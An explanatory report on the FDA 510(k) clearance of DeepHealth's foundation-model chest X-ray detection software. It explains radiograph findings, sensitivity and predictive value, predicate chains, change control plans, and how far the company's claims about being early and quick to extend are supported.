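# The FDA clearance of DeepHealth's foundation-model chest X-ray software

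## What was cleared, and the terms needed to judge it

Chest XRay is a computer program that marks suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays. Its maker is DeepHealth, a subsidiary of the US imaging company RadNet. On 16 September 2026, DeepHealth announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared the program. According to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026), it marks four kinds of finding: nodules, consolidation, abnormalities of the mediastinum and hila (the central part of the chest and the roots of the lungs), and abnormalities of the pleural space around the lungs. DeepHealth built it on a foundation model, which is trained on a large body of data and then adapted to particular tasks. DeepHealth says it is one of the first foundation-model products for chest X-rays to get FDA clearance, according to *Foundation Model-Based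 Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026).

The FDA gave the software a 510(k) clearance, which it grants when a new device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* points out that this equivalence does not show that patients do better.

The clearance was announced on 16 September, but the FDA may have made its decision some weeks earlier. For ChestView US, a similar program from the French company Gleamer, the FDA (2025) dated its clearance letter 27 February, and Gleamer (2025) announced the clearance almost a month later, on 25 March. The decision date for Chest XRay is still unclear because a search for the product's name finds no FDA record. There may be one under another name, since DeepHealth has renamed cleared software before. Its breast-imaging program ProFound Pro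 is now sold as Mammo Dx.

ChestView US is useful for understanding Chest XRay because it marks the same four categories, the FDA has published a fairly detailed summary of it, and DeepHealth's parent company, RadNet, now owns its maker, Gleamer. However, the FDA cleared the two products separately.

### What a chest radiograph shows

An X-ray machine sends a beam through the chest to a detector on the far side. Air stops very little of the beam, so healthy lung comes out dark. Bone stops much more and comes out white, while the heart, blood vessels and any fluid come out gray. The exam is quick, cheap and common. Qure.ai, another maker of chest X-ray software, puts the US total at about 70 million a year (Imaging Technology News, 2026).

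A radiograph is hard to read because it flattens the chest. Each point of the image records everything the beam passed through, so the ribs, collarbones, heart and vessels all overlap the lung. A pea-sized nodule behind a rib may change the brightness of the image there less than the rib does. Some of the lung sits behind the heart or below the dome of the diaphragm, where it barely shows in a front view. When fluid-filled lung touches the heart, the two are about equally bright and the heart's outline disappears, which radiologists use as a clue. A second image from the side recovers some of what the front view hides. A CT scan, which builds up the chest slice by slice, avoids most of the problem at a higher cost and radiation dose.

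The four categories differ a good deal in what they mean for a patient. The FDA summary of ChestView US describes the images Gleamer used to develop each one. Those descriptions are a reasonable guide to Chest XRay, though DeepHealth may define the categories differently.

A nodule is a roughly round spot in the lung. Most are harmless, such as scars from old infections, but an early lung cancer can look the same, and a missed one may keep growing until there is a reason to take another image. Consolidation is an area of lung where fluid, pus or other material has replaced the air. The usual cause is pneumonia, which needs prompt treatment, but some cancers produce the same white patch on an X-ray.

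The pleural space lies between the lung and the chest wall. Air there, called a pneumothorax, can make the lung collapse, and if pressure builds up the patient can die quickly. Fluid there, called a pleural effusion, often comes from heart failure, infection or cancer and is usually less urgent. ChestView US puts both under one label, so the clinician has to work out whether a box marked "pleural space abnormality" surrounds an emergency. The last category covers the mediastinum, the central part of the chest between the lungs, and the hila, where vessels and airways enter each lung. Gleamer developed this category from images in which one of these areas was enlarged and its outline deformed. Swollen lymph nodes, a tumour or a widened aorta can cause this.

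### One examination, from the machine to the screen

DeepHealth sells Chest XRay through its Radiology AI Suite, and the software is for adjunctive use, Hall reports, meaning it assists a clinician who is reading the image anyway. The FDA's description of Gleamer's ChestView US is the best public account of the steps in between. Products of this type work in much the same way, but the details below describe Gleamer's program.

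When a patient comes to an emergency department short of breath, a technologist might take front and side chest X-rays, which the machine stores in the hospital's image archive. A gateway, a small piece of connecting software, sends copies to ChestView US, which runs in the cloud. The algorithm produces a new image file containing a copy of the radiographs with a box around each suspicious region and the category name above the box. The box's outline is solid where the algorithm's confidence is high and dotted where it is lower. A footer gives the total number of boxes and lists the categories the software covers. The gateway then returns the file to the archive, where the doctor can open it beside the originals, which are unchanged and in the same order.

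If no region reaches the lower confidence level, the doctor gets the images back with a line of text to that effect, again with the list of categories. The list matters because a doctor can easily take an image without boxes for a normal one. The software doesn't mark findings outside the four categories, such as a broken rib or a misplaced feeding tube, however obvious they are. The third possible result is a caution that the software cannot process the examination, with the reason. One reason would be the patient's age, since Gleamer's clearance covers adults only.

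The FDA calls this arrangement a "concurrent reading aid", meaning the doctor can see the boxes while reading the radiograph. Gleamer's intended users include emergency physicians as well as radiologists. The first step of the route may eventually change, since GE HealthCare, which makes X-ray machines, said in December 2026 that it would explore with DeepHealth how to run AI on the machine itself, according to Imaging Technology News' *GE HealthCare, DeepHealth Expand Relationship in X-ray Imaging* (2026).

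### Detection, triage, diagnosis and drafting

Chest XRay is computer-aided detection software, which the FDA abbreviates as CADe. US regulations describe CADe devices as directing a clinician's attention to parts of an image that may reveal abnormalities. The clinician decides what the marked region shows and what to do about it.

Triage software (CADt) acts earlier, on the reading list. When it finds signs of an urgent condition, it alerts someone or moves the case up so that a doctor gets to it sooner. The FDA (2026) cleared a triage program, CXRDetectAI, in July 2026, under a separate regulation from the one that covers ChestView US. It checks chest radiographs for pleural effusion and pneumothorax, according to a summary by the consultancy Innolitics. Both kinds of software may detect the same collapsed lung, but a box drawn by detection software doesn't help until a doctor opens the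 file, which may be hours later on a busy night. DeepHealth announced a clearance for detection, though its own language blurs the distinction a little. Niccolò Stefani, who leads its clinical AI products, spoke of supporting "the urgency of high-impact acute care", as quoted by Imaging Technology News.

Some software also helps with diagnosis, typically by estimating how likely a marked spot is to be cancer. DeepHealth's mammogram product, Saige-Dx, is software of this type. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) lists it under "detection/diagnosis" software for lesions suspicious for cancer, with a decision dated 15 June 2026.

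Report drafting is the newest and most ambitious kind, since the software writes a first version of the text that the radiologist would otherwise dictate. *DeepHealth gets FDA nod for AI tool that reads ultrasounds, creates reports* (Reuter, 2026) describes an FDA-cleared DeepHealth tool that finds and characterizes lesions on breast ultrasound scans and automates the report. For chest radiographs, Aidoc is working on software that would draft preliminary reports covering more than 100 findings. The software has a "breakthrough" designation from the FDA, according to *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays* (Reuter, 2026). Harrison.ai announced the same status for its own drafting software in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). The designation gives a company closer contact with the FDA and priority in review, but not permission to sell.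 DeepHealth's chest X-ray software, which is limited to four categories and a box, does less than these drafting tools and is much easier to test.

### How to read the numbers

Detection software gives each suspected finding a score, and the maker chooses the threshold, called the operating point, above which a box appears. ChestView US has two operating points, which produce its dotted and solid boxes.

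In an invented example, 100 patients have a chest radiograph and 10 of them have a nodule. With the threshold at 50 on a scale of 100, the software flags 8 of those 10 and 9 of the 90 patients without a nodule. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the finding whom the software flags, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without the finding whom it does not flag, here 81 out of 90, or 90%. The software has flagged 17 patients in all and 8 of them have a nodule, so its positive predictive value, the share of flags that are correct, is only 47%.

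| Invented case | Nodules flagged | False flags | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 patients, threshold 50 | 8 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 80% | 90% | 47% |
| Same patients, threshold 80 | 5 of 10 | 1 of 90 | 50% | 99% | 83% |
| 1,000 patients, threshold 50 | 8 of 10 | 99 of 990 | 80% | 90% | 7% |

Raising the threshold to 80 removes nearly all the false flags but misses three more nodules. The better setting depends on whether a missed nodule or an unnecessary CT scan does more harm, which differs between a cancer clinic and an emergency department.

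The last row has the same software and threshold as the first, but nodules are a tenth as common. Sensitivity and specificity are unchanged, while the positive predictive value falls to 7%. Companies often test their software on image collections with an unusually large share of sick patients so that they have enough cases to count. The positive predictive value in such a test is higher than it would be among patients with less disease.

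The AUC, short for area under the curve, measures how well the scores rank patients with a nodule above those without one, and it doesn't depend on the threshold. Pairing each of the 10 patients who have a nodule with each of the 90 who don't makes 900 pairs. If the patient with the nodule has the higher score in 810 of them, the AUC is 0.90. Random scores would give about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC doesn't measure how many false boxes a radiologist will see in practice.

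All of these measures depend on the reference standard, the answer that the testers treat as correct, which for radiographs is often the judgement of a panel of radiologists. If the whole panel overlooks a nodule behind the heart and the software marks it, the result is counted as a false positive. The measures are also based on counts of patients, so a box in the wrong place on a patient who has a nodule elsewhere can still be counted as a success unless the testers also check the location.

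### The model and its makers

A task-specific model learns directly from labelled examples of what it must detect, such as thousands of radiographs marked to show whether there is a nodule and where. A foundation model first learns general patterns from a large body of data (pretraining). Its maker then adapts it to particular tasks, usually with labelled examples (fine-tuning). DeepHealth describes its model as broadly trained on large volumes of chest X-ray images, so "broad" here means many chest radiographs, and the model's range is much narrower than a general chatbot's. Both approaches can produce software that displays the same boxes and labels, so only tests can show whether pretraining makes the boxes more accurate.

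DeepHealth is wholly owned by RadNet, which runs outpatient imaging centres in the United States. In March 2026 RadNet announced that it had bought Gleamer, a Paris company with more than 700 customer contracts in 44 countries, for up to 230 million euros. It planned to fold Gleamer's products, including those for the lungs, into DeepHealth, according to AuntMinnie's *RadNet acquires Gleamer to expand DeepHealth's AI portfolio*. X-ray examinations make up nearly a quarter of RadNet's imaging volume, and RadNet expected savings from using Gleamer's software in its own centres. RadNet therefore sells this software and could also be one of its largest users.

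Chest XRay is probably a new version of ChestView US, but no source confirms it. The four categories match exactly, including the slightly odd grouping of mediastinum with hila, and the clearance came half a year after the purchase. DeepHealth already markets at least one other former Gleamer product, the spine-imaging program LumbarMR, according to AuntMinnie's *DeepHealth secures FDA clearance, CE marking for neuro, prostate AI*. The link in Hall to DeepHealth's press release also contains the words "next-generation", which suggests an earlier generation without naming one.

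On the other hand, DeepHealth had its own chest software before it acquired Gleamer. The FDA summary also describes ChestView US's method as "supervised deep learning" and doesn't mention a foundation model. This omission is limited evidence, because companies often use generic terms in these summaries. Innolitics' *Foundation Models in AI SaMD* gives the example of Aidoc, which used only the term "deep learning" in the FDA summary for its rib-fracture software but credited a foundation model in its press release.

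The accuracy figures that Gleamer submitted to the FDA apply only to ChestView US, even if the new software is descended from it. A new model can put its boxes in different places and miss different patients while using the same four labels.

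## The regulatory record: what a 510(k) clearance establishes

Chest XRay seems to have an FDA record under an older name, ChestView US. Innolitics' *MYN · Analyzer, Medical Image*, a list of clearances for software of this kind, gives a clearance date of 9 September 2026 for Gleamer's "ChestView US (1.1)", with the file number K252486. DeepHealth made its announcement a week later. Sectra's *Chest Xray*, a product page in an online marketplace for imaging software, gives Chest XRay as the trade name of a product cleared in the US as ChestView US, with Gleamer as the manufacturer and DeepHealth as the distributor. The page was online before the new clearance, so it must refer to the older version, which AccessGUDID's *ChestView US*, an entry in the US device register, lists as 1.0.X.

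K252486 is very probably the Chest XRay clearance, because the name, maker and date all match well. The version number fits badly, since going from 1.0 to 1.1 is a modest step for software that DeepHealth presents as a new generation built on a foundation model, but companies number their versions as they like.

The file number also gives a rough filing date, because the FDA numbers submissions in order of arrival. A rival product's file, K251934, is about 550 places earlier in the sequence and arrived on 24 June 2025. Gleamer therefore probably filed in August 2025, some months before RadNet announced that it had bought the company. The review would have taken a little over a year, compared with 267 days for version 1.0, according to the 510k Database (2026).

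A search found no 510(k) summary for K252486, though the FDA may have posted one. The summary is the public document in which a company describes its device and its tests. Without it, the training data and the predicate are unknown (version 1.0 would be the natural choice of predicate). It is also unclear whether the patients and users are the same as before, whether Gleamer ran a new reader study or only compared the new version with the old one, and whether the FDA authorized a plan for later changes. The older file, K241620, is the best available guide to what the FDA asks for.

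### From intended use to decision

A company begins a 510(k) by stating what its device is for. The intended use is the device's general purpose, and the indications are the specifics, such as which patients and which findings it covers.

According to the file the FDA (2025) released for ChestView US, the software is intended to help doctors by marking suspicious regions on chest radiographs. Its indications cover only front and side images of adults who have symptoms such as breathlessness, cough or pain, or whose doctor suspects a problem in the lungs, airways, mediastinum, hila or pleural space. They seem to exclude screening healthy people for lung cancer.

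The company then picks a predicate, which doesn't have to be the closest match. Gleamer chose Imagen's Aorta-CAD, which marks calcium deposits in the aorta and widened aortas. Imagen also had Chest-CAD, cleared in 2021, whose categories include the lungs, the pleura, and the mediastinum and hila. Chest-CAD looks like a closer match, and Gleamer doesn't explain in its summary why it didn't choose it. One possible reason is that Aorta-CAD names a finding, as ChestView US does, while Chest-CAD sorts suspicious regions by body part.

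Next comes a comparison of the two devices. Gleamer's looked roughly like this:

| | ChestView US | Aorta-CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Findings marked | Nodule, consolidation, pleural space abnormality, mediastinum/hila abnormality | Aortic calcification, dilated aorta |
| Images | Digital chest radiographs | Digital chest radiographs |
| Patients | Adults | Adults |
| Users | Radiologists and emergency physicians | Physicians |
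| Place in the work | Open beside the images during reading | Open beside the images during reading |
| Method | Supervised deep learning | Supervised deep learning |
| Where it runs | Cloud | Cloud |

The main difference, in the first row, is a large one for patients, since a program that finds calcium in the aorta is no use for finding a collapsed lung. The FDA could still call the devices equivalent because the legal test is whether the new device has the same intended use as the predicate, and whether any difference in technology raises different questions of safety and effectiveness.

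Gleamer argued that both programs have the same purpose, to mark regions of a chest radiograph for a doctor to consider, and that marking different regions changes the indications but not the intended use. Both programs also raise the same kinds of safety questions, since either can miss a finding or put a box on healthy tissue, and a doctor can come to rely on it too much. Software that sent patients home without a doctor's reading would raise different questions.

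This is the applicant's reasoning, since Gleamer wrote the summary. The FDA's letter accepts the conclusion and gives no argument of its own.

Gleamer also had to supply tests. It ran the software on 3,884 stored cases, and it had doctors read 240 cases with and without the boxes, in two sessions at least a month apart so that they would not remember the images. Both tests covered Gleamer's own four categories. Gleamer reported no test of ChestView US against Aorta-CAD, although it concluded in its summary that the new product "performs as well as Aorta-CAD". That statement makes more sense as the wording a 510(k) calls for than as a literal claim, because the two programs look for different things.

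The last step is the decision. The FDA found ChestView US substantially equivalent, which allowed Gleamer to sell it for the stated indications.

### The rule for medical image analyzers

ChestView US falls under 21 CFR 892.2070, the federal regulation for "medical image analyzers". This category includes software for mammograms, breast ultrasound, lung nodules and tooth decay. Dental products account for 16 of the 20 most recent clearances that Innolitics lists. Under the regulation, a maker may not intend its analyzer to replace a radiologist's review, triage patients or recommend a diagnosis.

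The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and image analyzers are in the middle one, class II. Class II devices have to meet the general rules on manufacturing and labeling, and usually also special controls, which are extra requirements written for their type of device. The special controls for image analyzers are fairly demanding as written.

The most important requirement is that the maker show, with methods it fixed in advance, that the software improves how well clinicians read images from the kind of patients it is meant for. Showing that the software is accurate on its own isn't enough. The test cases must also include enough patients from important subgroups to estimate performance in each. A subgroup might be patients with a second disease that could confuse the reading, or patients imaged on a particular type of X-ray machine.

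Other controls require the maker to document each major component of the algorithm and its limitations, and to analyze hazards and cybersecurity. The labeling, meaning the instructions and other material supplied with the product, must warn of situations in which the software may fail, such as when images are poor. It must also summarize the tests and break the results down by factors such as lesion type and imaging equipment.

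The public summary of ChestView US does not include such a breakdown or the number of images Gleamer trained on. To learn how the software performs on its own X-ray machines, a hospital would have to check the labeling or ask the company. Summaries vary widely in this respect. The one reproduced in Innolitics' *qXR-Detect*, for a competing program from Qure.ai, describes a training set of about 2.5 million scans from the US, the EU, India, Vietnam and Brazil, and a test set drawn mostly from 40 US states.

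The regulation sets no minimum for the improvement in readers' performance, so the FDA could have cleared Chest XRay on the basis of a small gain. It also requires standalone tests, side-by-side comparisons or a reader study "as applicable", which leaves unclear how much testing a new version of a cleared product needs. Gleamer may have run a full reader study for version 1.1, or it may have persuaded the FDA that a comparison with version 1.0 was sufficient.

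### Chains of predicates

A common criticism of the 510(k) route is that predicates form chains. The FDA clears a second device because it resembles the first, then a third because it resembles the second. Each clearance may be reasonable, yet the last device can differ greatly from the first, which may itself have reached the market on little evidence.

A single clearance can span a large difference between a device and its predicate. On 28 August 2026 the FDA cleared Rayvolve AZchest, a chest X-ray program from the French company AZmed, as equivalent to AZmed's own Rayvolve, which looks for fractures, dislocations and fluid in joints on X-rays of bones. AZmed argued that the two are applications of the same core software and that moving from bones to the chest does not create a new intended use. It also cited a GE HealthCare product as a "reference device", to show that marking findings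 on chest radiographs was established practice. AZchest comes under a neighbouring regulation for software that also helps with diagnosis, but equivalence works the same way there. The predicate's file number also dates from 2026, so the cleared version could have been on sale for only a few months.

In both French files, the comparison of methods consists essentially of the words "supervised deep learning", which would apply equally to a small network trained on ten thousand labelled radiographs and a foundation model fine-tuned on them. A company could therefore replace one with the other, and the comparison table might not change.

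The usual reply is that equivalence mainly determines which rules apply, and that these rules require new tests for the new findings. AZmed made this argument, citing a standalone test and a reader study on chest radiographs. The reply is mostly right for ChestView US, because Gleamer tested the software's nodule detection on nodules, and those results don't depend on how good Aorta-CAD is.

But new testing answers only part of the objection, because later products in a chain also inherit the standard of evidence. If the first product reached the market with a reader study on a few hundred stored cases and no follow-up of patients, the next company can reasonably expect to do the same. No company in the chain has to provide stronger evidence, however much the software changes.

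### Clearance, approval and breakthrough status

News reports often call a cleared device "approved", which is a different status. The FDA approves devices through premarket approval, a process mostly for the highest-risk class. The company has to show that its device is reasonably safe and effective using evidence about the device itself, without relying on a predicate. A company that presents a 510(k) clearance as official approval breaks misbranding rules, and the FDA's clearance letters refer companies to the relevant regulation. Its letter to Gleamer adds that the equivalence decision doesn't mean the product meets other legal requirements. For example, Gleamer still has to follow quality rules and report adverse events.

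Clearance also does not prove that patients do better. Gleamer's two tests used stored radiographs, not patients awaiting treatment, and a panel of radiologists had already determined the correct findings for the reader study. The tests can show that doctors find more with the software's boxes. For a patient to benefit, doctors must also act on a boxed finding they would otherwise have missed, a further examination may have to confirm it, and earlier treatment must make a difference. This may take minutes for a large pneumothorax or years for a nodule, and some patients will have CT scans for harmless scars.

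A breakthrough designation comes much earlier in a product's life. A company must convince the FDA that its device could treat or diagnose a life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating condition more effectively. The device must also meet at least one other criterion, such as having no cleared alternative or offering significant advantages over existing ones. The FDA bases its decision on what it can reasonably expect of the device, so a company can receive the designation before finishing the product, as Aidoc did with its drafting software, according to Reuter. The designation is therefore weaker evidence that a product works than a clearance is.

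### Changing the software after clearance

A software company may want to retrain its model every few months. Normally it needs a new 510(k) for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. But it can ask the FDA to authorize a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what results will be acceptable. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission.

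Qure.ai's qXR-Detect has such a plan, which allows two changes. The program draws boxes in six categories, including lung, pleura, bone and hardware, and the FDA cleared it on 16 January 2026 after 206 days, according to the 510k Database's *K251934 qXR-Detect*.

The first is retraining. Qure.ai may train the existing model on new, high-quality radiographs of adults from different parts of the US, without changing the model's design. It must then compare the retrained model with the original on a fixed set of test images. The company says the main risks are that the model may fit the new data too closely, or pick up a bias if those data are unbalanced.

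The second, more substantial change is to the encoder, the part of a detection model that turns pixels into a compact numerical description of the image. Other parts usually then turn this description into boxes and labels. The encoder in qXR-Detect is a convolutional network, which builds its description from small neighbouring areas. Qure.ai may replace it with a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and relates each patch to all the others. The rest of the program stays the same. Many foundation models for images use vision transformers, so the plan gives Qure.ai a way to put a foundation model into a product that the FDA has already cleared.

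Under the plan, Qure.ai will explore this replacement if a better encoder becomes available. The version that the FDA cleared uses the older design, but Innolitics' survey of foundation models in medical devices describes the replacement as if it had already happened.

For either change, the new model must improve performance without getting worse in any of the six categories. Qure.ai then locks the model so it does not keep learning in hospitals, releases it to all customers and tells them about the change through new labeling. The company may not use the plan to add outputs, widen the indications or change how doctors use the program. A significant change outside the plan needs a new submission, and the product would be illegal to sell without one.

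This arrangement is sensible, but Qure.ai's summary leaves two gaps. It doesn't include the numerical results that a new model must reach, and the tests it lists for the two changes don't include a new reader study. Those tests measure the software's own accuracy, including whether its boxes are in the right place. After a change of encoder, the published reader results would still come from doctors working with the old model. The new model might be more accurate on average but make different mistakes that doctors are worse at catching.

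The 510k Database shows that the FDA authorized no such plan for version 1.0 of ChestView US, which is consistent with Gleamer filing again for version 1.1. If version 1.1 has a plan like Qure.ai's, DeepHealth could retrain the model on more images under that plan. DeepHealth designed the foundation model to speed up the development of additional findings, according to Imaging Technology News. But a fifth category of finding would be a new output outside the plan, so DeepHealth would need another clearance for it, however quickly the model learned the task.

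That clearance might come faster than the last one, because companies can use a shorter route, the Special 510(k), for some changes to their own devices. According to Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026), the FDA authorized 86 AI devices between April and June 2026, and 12 of them took this route. Some of those 12 submissions covered changes to what the model produces or which patients it covers. Change control plans appeared in 12 of the 86 records.

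### Foundation models and proposed exemptions

The regulation for image analyzers has no separate requirements for foundation models. Its special controls apply to any type of image-analysis algorithm. According to Innolitics, only two 510(k) summaries had used the term "foundation model" by May 2026. Both were for CT triage products from Aidoc, cleared in January and February 2026. These products went through the usual 510(k) review, which supports the view that foundation models go through the same process as other algorithms.

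The FDA could still ask for more through its guidance documents, which recommend what a submission should contain without changing the regulation. It is unclear whether the agency has issued any guidance in 2025 or 2026 that sets special expectations for imaging software built on foundation models. FDA reviewers probably know more about these models than the public does, because the special controls require companies to submit a detailed description of the algorithm. Innolitics, which prepares submissions for clients, thinks companies use familiar terms in the public summaries partly to make equivalence easier to argue and partly to reveal less to competitors.

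The FDA's public list of AI devices doesn't fill this gap. Carey's *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update* reported that the FDA added 211 devices in July 2025, about 81% of them in radiology. The FDA supplied documents such as summaries but left out most of what companies had submitted. It has planned to tag products that contain foundation models, but Innolitics still described the tags as a future step in May 2026. It is unclear whether they have appeared since then. Without them, there is no official count to check DeepHealth's statement that its product is one of the first.

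In January 2021 the US health department proposed exempting dozens of device types from 510(k) review, including several kinds of radiology AI, but the government withdrew the proposal that April. No general exemption for image analyzers seems to have followed, since the FDA was still issuing 510(k) decisions under 21 CFR 892.2070 on 16 November 2026, according to Innolitics' list. These records don't rule out a narrower exemption, such as one for companies that already have a cleared product, or show whether the FDA is considering one.

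An exemption would reduce what outsiders can learn. Makers of exempt class II devices still have to meet the special controls, so they would have to run the same tests. But the FDA would not check the results before the product went on sale, and hospitals and researchers would have no 510(k) summary to read.

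## Company statements: early, quick to extend and widely used

Without a 510(k) summary for the new version, nearly everything the public knows about the model inside Chest XRay comes from DeepHealth. In its September announcement, carried by Imaging Technology News, the company called the software one of the first of its kind and said the foundation model would help it add findings faster. It also said that a product already used in Europe runs on the same underlying model and analyzes more than 2.8 million examinations a year. FDA records can help check whether the software was among the first, but the claims about speed and use have almost no support beyond the company's own statements.

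### One of the first

DeepHealth limits its claim to chest X-ray software. The FDA had cleared a foundation-model radiology product from Aidoc 21 months earlier. The table, based mostly on Innolitics' May 2026 survey, lists the main clearances that the makers or Innolitics have linked to foundation models.

| FDA clearance | Product | Images | Basis for the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2024 | Aidoc, rib fracture triage | CT | Aidoc's announcement |
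| 7 January 2026 | Aidoc, CARE Multi-Triage CT Body | CT | FDA summary |
| 16 January 2026 | Qure.ai, qXR-Detect | Chest X-ray | Plan for a possible change of encoder |
| 26 February 2026 | Aidoc, CARE triage for four findings | CT | FDA summary |
| 3 March 2026 | Harrison.ai, Annalise Enterprise | Chest X-ray, as Innolitics describes it | Innolitics' inference |
| 9 September 2026 (probable) | DeepHealth, Chest XRay | Chest X-ray | DeepHealth's announcement |

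The rib fracture software was a new version of an existing triage product. Aidoc rebuilt it on a foundation model called CARE1, according to the company's announcement on The ICE Community, a site for people who maintain medical equipment. CARE Multi-Triage CT Body is much broader. It checks CT scans for 14 urgent problems, 11 of which were added by the January clearance, according to AuntMinnie's *Aidoc secures new FDA clearance for CT triage system*. Its link to a foundation model is also better documented, because Aidoc told the FDA that it had "fine tuned" the algorithm from one, in a summary extracted by Innolitics (2026).

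Two chest X-ray products in the table came before DeepHealth's, but the case that either uses a foundation model is weak. The FDA-cleared version of qXR-Detect uses an older kind of network, though Qure.ai has permission to add a vision transformer later. Innolitics bases its case for Annalise Enterprise on Harrison.ai's launch of a separate foundation model and on the more than 120 findings that its chest X-ray software covers. But a conventional network can also learn many findings at once, and companies often keep their newest models in research for years. Innolitics' own list, for example, includes Paige Prostate, a tissue-slide program cleared in 2021, although Innolitics notes that the product runs on an older method and that its maker's foundation model came later.

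No earlier chest X-ray product seems to have a documented foundation model, so DeepHealth's claim to be "one of the first" is probably fair. The claim is also very hard to disprove, because a rival may have used such a model and written only "deep learning" in its summary, and because "one of the first" allows for several rivals.

The definition of a foundation model is also loose. Developers of medical software have long started from networks pretrained on everyday photographs, so whether an older product counts depends on how much pretraining the definition requires and on what kinds of images. Official tags might not settle the question, because the FDA compiles its public list of AI devices mainly by looking for AI-related terms in the public documents. A foundation-model tag compiled in the same way would miss every company that avoids the term.

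DeepHealth could settle its part of the question of who was first by publishing what data it used to pretrain the model, how it did the pretraining, and how much of that model is in the cleared product. Rivals would have to publish the same details to establish which company was first.

### Chest X-ray products with only a designation

Several more ambitious products have had similar headlines with only a breakthrough designation, which doesn't allow a company to sell them.

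Cognita CXR received its designation by March 2026. It is a vision-language model that takes in X-ray images and drafts a full report for a radiologist to correct. According to *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation* (Hall, 2026), the model's maker, Mosaic Clinical Technologies, cites an 18% gain in reading efficiency and improvements of 16% to 65% in detection, depending on the finding. These figures are preliminary and internal, and Hall does not give the number of readers or cases, so they are of little use for comparison.

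Aidoc followed in June with First Read, the report-drafting software that Reuter described. A week after DeepHealth's September announcement, Hall (2026) reported in *FDA Issues Breakthrough Device Designation for AI CXR Triage Software* that Aidoc had received another designation, for chest X-ray triage software. The software looks for a collapsed lung or lobe and for pneumomediastinum, which is air in the central part of the chest. Harrison.ai's drafting software received a designation in November.

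The FDA does not seem to have cleared any of the four by early December 2026, so none of them changes DeepHealth's place in the order of clearances. Some may be cleared soon. CARE Multi-Triage CT Body received its designation on 7 August 2025, according to Imaging Technology News (2026), and was cleared five months later.

### Adding findings faster

DeepHealth's claim that the foundation model speeds up work on new findings is plausible. A model that has already learned what ribs and lungs usually look like may need far fewer labeled examples to learn a new finding, such as rib fractures. *Chest X-ray Foundation Model with Global and Local Representations Integration* (2025) reports such a reduction for a research model.

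DeepHealth has published no figures on how much time this saves it, but other companies have made bolder claims. Aidoc said in its rib fracture announcement that foundation models shrink timelines "from years to weeks". The chief executive of Lunit, a South Korean maker of imaging AI, said that customers could build models on its platform "in a matter of weeks". Both companies sell products of this kind, and neither explains which stages of the work its claim covers.

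Training is only one stage in bringing software for a new finding to hospitals. In a hypothetical example, a company might spend 8 months labelling images and training a model, then 16 months on tests and FDA review. If pretraining cut the 8 months to one, the software would reach hospitals after 17 months instead of 24. That would be useful, but well short of "years to weeks". The 16 months are plausible, since the review of ChestView US 1.1 alone seems to have taken more than a year.

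Pretraining doesn't remove the need for test cases either. Aidoc ran its main study of CARE Multi-Triage CT Body on 1,769 scans from six US sites, with three senior radiologists supplying the reference standard. The company had to show an AUC above 0.95 for findings such as liver injury and pelvic fracture. It reported 0.998 or more for liver and kidney injuries and 0.989 for pelvic fractures. These are very good results for software fine-tuned from a foundation model, but they don't show that a task-specific model would have done worse or taken longer to develop.

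Aidoc's sequence of clearances is still the best public evidence for the claim. The company went from one finding in December 2024 to 11 in a single submission in January 2026, and another four in February. The review times add little evidence. The FDA (2024) reviewed the rib fracture software in 26 days, but through a Special 510(k), which is the shorter route. The FDA (2026) took 112 days to review the broad CT product, which was a traditional submission.

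The sequence also leaves out the initial investment. Aidoc was entering its third year of foundation-model research when it announced the rib fracture clearance, and it acknowledged that such models take vast resources to build. A company recovers that investment only if it adds enough findings afterwards.

DeepHealth has yet to add a new category of finding in the United States. Chest XRay covers the same four categories that the FDA cleared for ChestView US about 18 months earlier. This doesn't count heavily against the claim that the software is quick to extend, since a company replacing a product's underlying model may sensibly keep everything else the same. But the evidence will have to come from later products. DeepHealth could test the claim by building one detector for a new finding from the foundation model and another from scratch, then publishing how many labelled images and months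 each needed to reach the same accuracy. Outsiders can make a cruder check by counting the new categories in DeepHealth's clearances over the next two years or so.

### The work with HOPPR

DeepHealth has some experience of quick development through HOPPR, which sells developers access to foundation models for medical imaging. The two companies announced a partnership in September 2024, which DeepHealth expected to help create new products "more quickly and efficiently" (Axente, 2024, *Radnet's DeepHealth and HOPPR forge partnership to advance AI in healthcare*). They planned to bring a general model to market, drawing on DeepHealth's data and clinical expertise, and to fine-tune versions of it for breast, prostate and lung cancer (AuntMinnieEurope, *DeepHealth partners with HOPPR on foundational AI model*).

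HOPPR released a chest radiography model in July 2025, with DeepHealth as its first commercial partner. By then DeepHealth had fine-tuned several models and deployed a chest X-ray classifier "within weeks", according to Imaging Technology News' *HOPPR Releases New Chest Radiography Model* (2025). Sham Sokka, DeepHealth's chief operating and technology officer, said in the article that the approach had significantly reduced development costs.

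This claim is more concrete than the one about Chest XRay because it refers to finished work. But the announcement includes no accuracy figures, and it is unclear what the classifier detected or where DeepHealth deployed it. Developing a classifier in weeks may be realistic if the company uses it internally, without the testing that a product for sale needs.

The evidence suggests that HOPPR's model is not the one inside Chest XRay. DeepHealth calls its foundation model proprietary in the web address of the press release that Hall links to. Gleamer, which seems to have made the cleared software, probably filed for clearance in August 2025, when it was still an independent company and HOPPR's model had been on general sale for only a few weeks. HOPPR also released its model for binary classification, which gives a yes-or-no answer about an image, while Chest XRay also has to show where the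 abnormality is. None of this is conclusive, and "proprietary" could loosely describe a model that DeepHealth developed from someone else's.

### 2.8 million examinations a year

The figure of more than 2.8 million examinations a year, or about 7,700 a day, is for the European version of Chest XRay. That version has a CE mark, which a medical device needs for sale in the European Union. The mark is on record, but it is not evidence of how many hospitals use the product or how often.

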